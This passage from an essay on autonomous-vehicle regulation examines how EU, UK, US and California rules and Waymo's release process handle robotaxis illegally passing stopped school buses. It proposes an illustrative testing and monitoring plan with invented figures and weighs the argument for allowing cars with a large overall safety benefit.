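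The minimum set of scenarios covers lane changes, turns, emergency braking, motorway entries and exits, toll stations and parking, but not stopped school buses. Manufacturers must generate further scenarios themselves, and if the car depends on remote staff, these must include failures on the remote side. One such failure is a remote worker giving the wrong answer to a query from the car, as happened in Austin in January 2026.

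The regulation also sets a criterion for overall risk. It defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" above that of comparable manual driving, and a footnote suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with one per 92 million for American drivers in 2013. A manufacturer could comfortably meet this limit even if its vehicles ignored school bus stop arms.

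The data that European cars must record also have a gap. They include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and every exchange with a remote operator, along with the software version. A car can drive past a stopped bus without any of these events, so the required log might not show it.

For most uses, the EU also limits how many cars can have the same fault by letting manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year under its small-series scheme, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. A 2026 amendment lifted the limit only for automated valet parking.

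Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, a car must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act treats these as separate conditions and defines "legally" as an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A company therefore couldn't make up for illegal passes by avoiding injuries elsewhere. How much evidence a company will need for each kind of infraction depends on a statement of safety principles and further regulations. The government planned to have the whole regulatory system running in the second half of 2027.

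In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA mostly acts after the cars are on the road. A company needs no federal approval of how its software drives. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the global agreement are expected to begin adopting its rules into national law or give notice of why they can't. In October, NHTSA submitted an outline to the UN group with possible chapters on work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These topics closely resemble Waymo's recent problems, but the outline has only headings so far.

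NHTSA is also seeking to renew its crash reporting rules in a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants the rules to require companies to report miles driven and any use of remote assistance. The mileage would fill a gap, but a school district would still need to know how many school buses the vehicles had encountered.

California's approach is the most mixed. Drafts of its new rules asked applicants for both a detailed safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. Since July 2026, state law has also let police issue notices of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. After Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, the DMV made their return to freeways conditional on evidence about construction zones and emergency vehicles, the situations in which the cars had failed. It would have been better to ask for that evidence before the cars first drove on freeways.

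### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo uses its crash data to check its cars after approving them, and it had a readiness process long before it had 271 million miles of driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes methods for three layers: the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet. The company bases approval on these methods together, then monitors the cars to see whether they meet the metrics used for approval. This monitoring is close to what UL 4600 requires of safety performance indicators.

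In May 2025, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo published a longer list of release criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. The criteria include predicted collision risk, tests of collision avoidance, interactions with vulnerable road users and compliance with the rules of the road. The last two apply directly to how a system handles a stopped school bus. On paper, a good result on one criterion, such as a low average collision risk, does not make up for a bad result on another.

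Three months later, Waymo released the software that drove past school buses. That release presumably went through some version of this process. Waymo has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its tests lacked the right kind of encounter or whether a category as broad as "rules of the road" hid the failures. A car that obeys a million speed limits and ignores 20 school bus stop arms has an excellent compliance rate. If the criterion is an average over all traffic rules, it can hide failures in a particular situation, just as crashes per million miles can.

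Monitoring partly worked. Waymo's systems detected the first known violation on the day it happened, and engineers then noticed that the rate had increased. But the cars kept driving near school buses for weeks while the company investigated and installed a fix. As far as the public documents show, nobody had decided beforehand how many violations would be too many.

### A plan for stopped school buses

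The following plan shows what adequate evidence could look like for this one class. Its numbers are all invented, but a company or a regulator could replace them with real ones.

The class is every stopped school bus for which state law requires the car to stop. The tests need to cover at least these variants:

- the car comes from behind, from the front or out of a side street
- the bus is long or short, in low sun, in rain or partly hidden
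- other drivers wait, or they pass the bus illegally
- the lights turn from amber to red as the car arrives
- the car is waiting in a place where it appears to block the bus

The last variant would have exposed the 2025 fault. The tests also need buses that do not require a stop, such as a parked one with its lights off, because a car that stops for every yellow vehicle would pass all the other tests.

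Suppose the fleet must stop for school buses 5,000 times a week, including 300 times in Austin. The company cannot get this count from the cars' logs alone, because a car that fails to recognise a bus will not log the encounter. It should compare its cars' positions with the school district's records of where and when each bus put its stop arm out.

The criterion is at most one illegal pass in 10,000 required stops, whoever made the mistake. In Austin that allows about one per school year. The company then collects evidence in stages, and each stage has to go without an illegal pass:

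| Stage | Required stops | Failure rate it supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test track, with a real bus and dummies | 300 | Below 1% |
| Simulation, with varied buses, streets and light | 30,000 | Below 0.01%, if the simulator is realistic |
| Public roads, with a trained operator in the car | 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| First weeks without an operator | 30,000 | Below 0.01% |

A hundred test cars that each meet three stopped buses a day would finish the third stage in ten school days. An encounter counts as a failure if the operator has to brake for the bus. The confidence figures hold only if the encounters are independent, so 300 runs past one bus on one sunny morning would not be enough.

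Before launch, the road evidence in the table reaches only 0.1%, and the last factor of ten depends on the simulator. The company could close this gap by keeping operators in the cars for 30,000 stops, which would take the same test fleet about 100 school days, more than half a school year. Under this plan, someone has to decide whether that delay is worthwhile, which is a judgement about cost and risk.

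Remote agents' mistakes can push a system over the allowed rate even if its software is perfect. If cars request remote help at 10% of stopped buses, and agents wrongly tell them to go in 1% of those cases, the cars will pass one stopped bus in 1,000, ten times the allowed rate. The company can measure the agents' error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. It could also require a second agent to agree before a car may pass any bus. If the two agents made mistakes independently, cars would wrongly pass only one bus in 100,000, but both agents could easily misread the same dark or blurred picture.

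Once the cars are in service, the company counts required stops and illegal passes for each city and each software release. It searches its own logs and collects bus camera footage, police notices and complaints. Someone outside the software team reviews a random sample of encounters logged as successful.

The company also fixes its responses before launch, when it has no bad week to explain away:

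| What happens | Chance of this if the cars just meet the criterion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives on while a child is crossing | Not relevant; one case is enough | No driverless cars near school bus routes from that day |
| Two illegal passes in one city in four weeks | 0.7%, with 300 required stops a week | Operators in the cars near bus routes in that city |
| Three illegal passes across the fleet in one week | 1.4%, with 5,000 required stops a week | Back to the previous release, or the same restriction everywhere |

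Austin reported 1.5 violations a week, a rate at which the second trigger would probably have activated within two weeks. The third would raise a false alarm about once every two years, which seems tolerable. A restriction should end only when corrected software has passed the test stages again, not when violations stop, because they also stop during the summer holidays.

### Should a large net benefit be enough?

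The plan assumes that local failures matter even when the total is excellent. Some people would call that a dangerous luxury.

The best-known argument for allowing automated cars early comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model of future road deaths to compare allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of possible futures, the early start nearly always saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. It saves a few people each year at first, and the cars improve faster because they are on the road, so later years are safer too.

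Waymo's case looks far stronger than the one in the model, since its injury crash rate is 82% below the human rate. If regulators had kept its cars off the road until they handled every school bus correctly, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 841 more injury crashes by Waymo's count. The people in those crashes matter as much as the children at the bus stop, but nobody can identify them, so nobody can write letters on their behalf as a school district did for the children.

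Koopman accepts that fewer injuries are better, but he and William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a safe vehicle also must not drive negligently, break the law or shift risk onto vulnerable people, even if it reduces injuries overall. We already hold human drivers to similar limits. A paramedic who has saved fifty lives, for example, still gets a ticket for driving past a school bus's extended stop arm.

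A shift in risk from one group to another is especially hard to see in an injury total. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 car occupants and 5 children at bus stops each year, and robotaxis would injure 10 occupants and 20 children. Total injuries would fall by 71%, but injuries to children, who did not choose to ride in a robotaxi, would quadruple. Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is good evidence against such a shift for pedestrians as a whole, but it doesn't rule one out for children getting off school buses, because they are too small a group to affect that figure much.

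The RAND side has a good answer, which is that restrictions also shift risk. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, which make up 24% of a school week. Suppose Waymo drives 200,000 miles a week in Austin, spread evenly, and people would drive the lost miles themselves. By Waymo's figures for the city, its injury crash rate is 0.52 per million miles and the human rate is 3.25, so the restriction would cause one extra injury crash every seven or eight weeks. Waymo's cars were illegally passing about 1.5 school buses a week. Counting only the number of injuries, the restriction would prevent as many as it causes only if at least one illegal pass in 11 hurts somebody, and the real share was almost certainly much lower.

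That calculation suggests the school district was not obviously right, but it counts a bruised adult and a child run over by a car as one injury each. It also assumes that the only choices are to stop the service or leave it alone. Koopman's argument is stronger on this point, because Waymo could have put operators in its cars near bus routes or sent the cars along other streets. If rerouting eliminated a tenth as many driverless miles as stopping the service would, the break-even point would drop to about one illegal pass in 110. Putting operators on board might not eliminate any, though Waymo would have to pay their wages.

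So the net benefit is a strong reason to let a fleet with Waymo's record drive, but a weak reason to leave a known fault in place when the company can contain it cheaply. The hard cases are faults that nobody can contain without stopping most of the service. Driving data won't settle those cases, because the two sides disagree about whether people who gain from safer cars may impose a small extra danger on people who don't.
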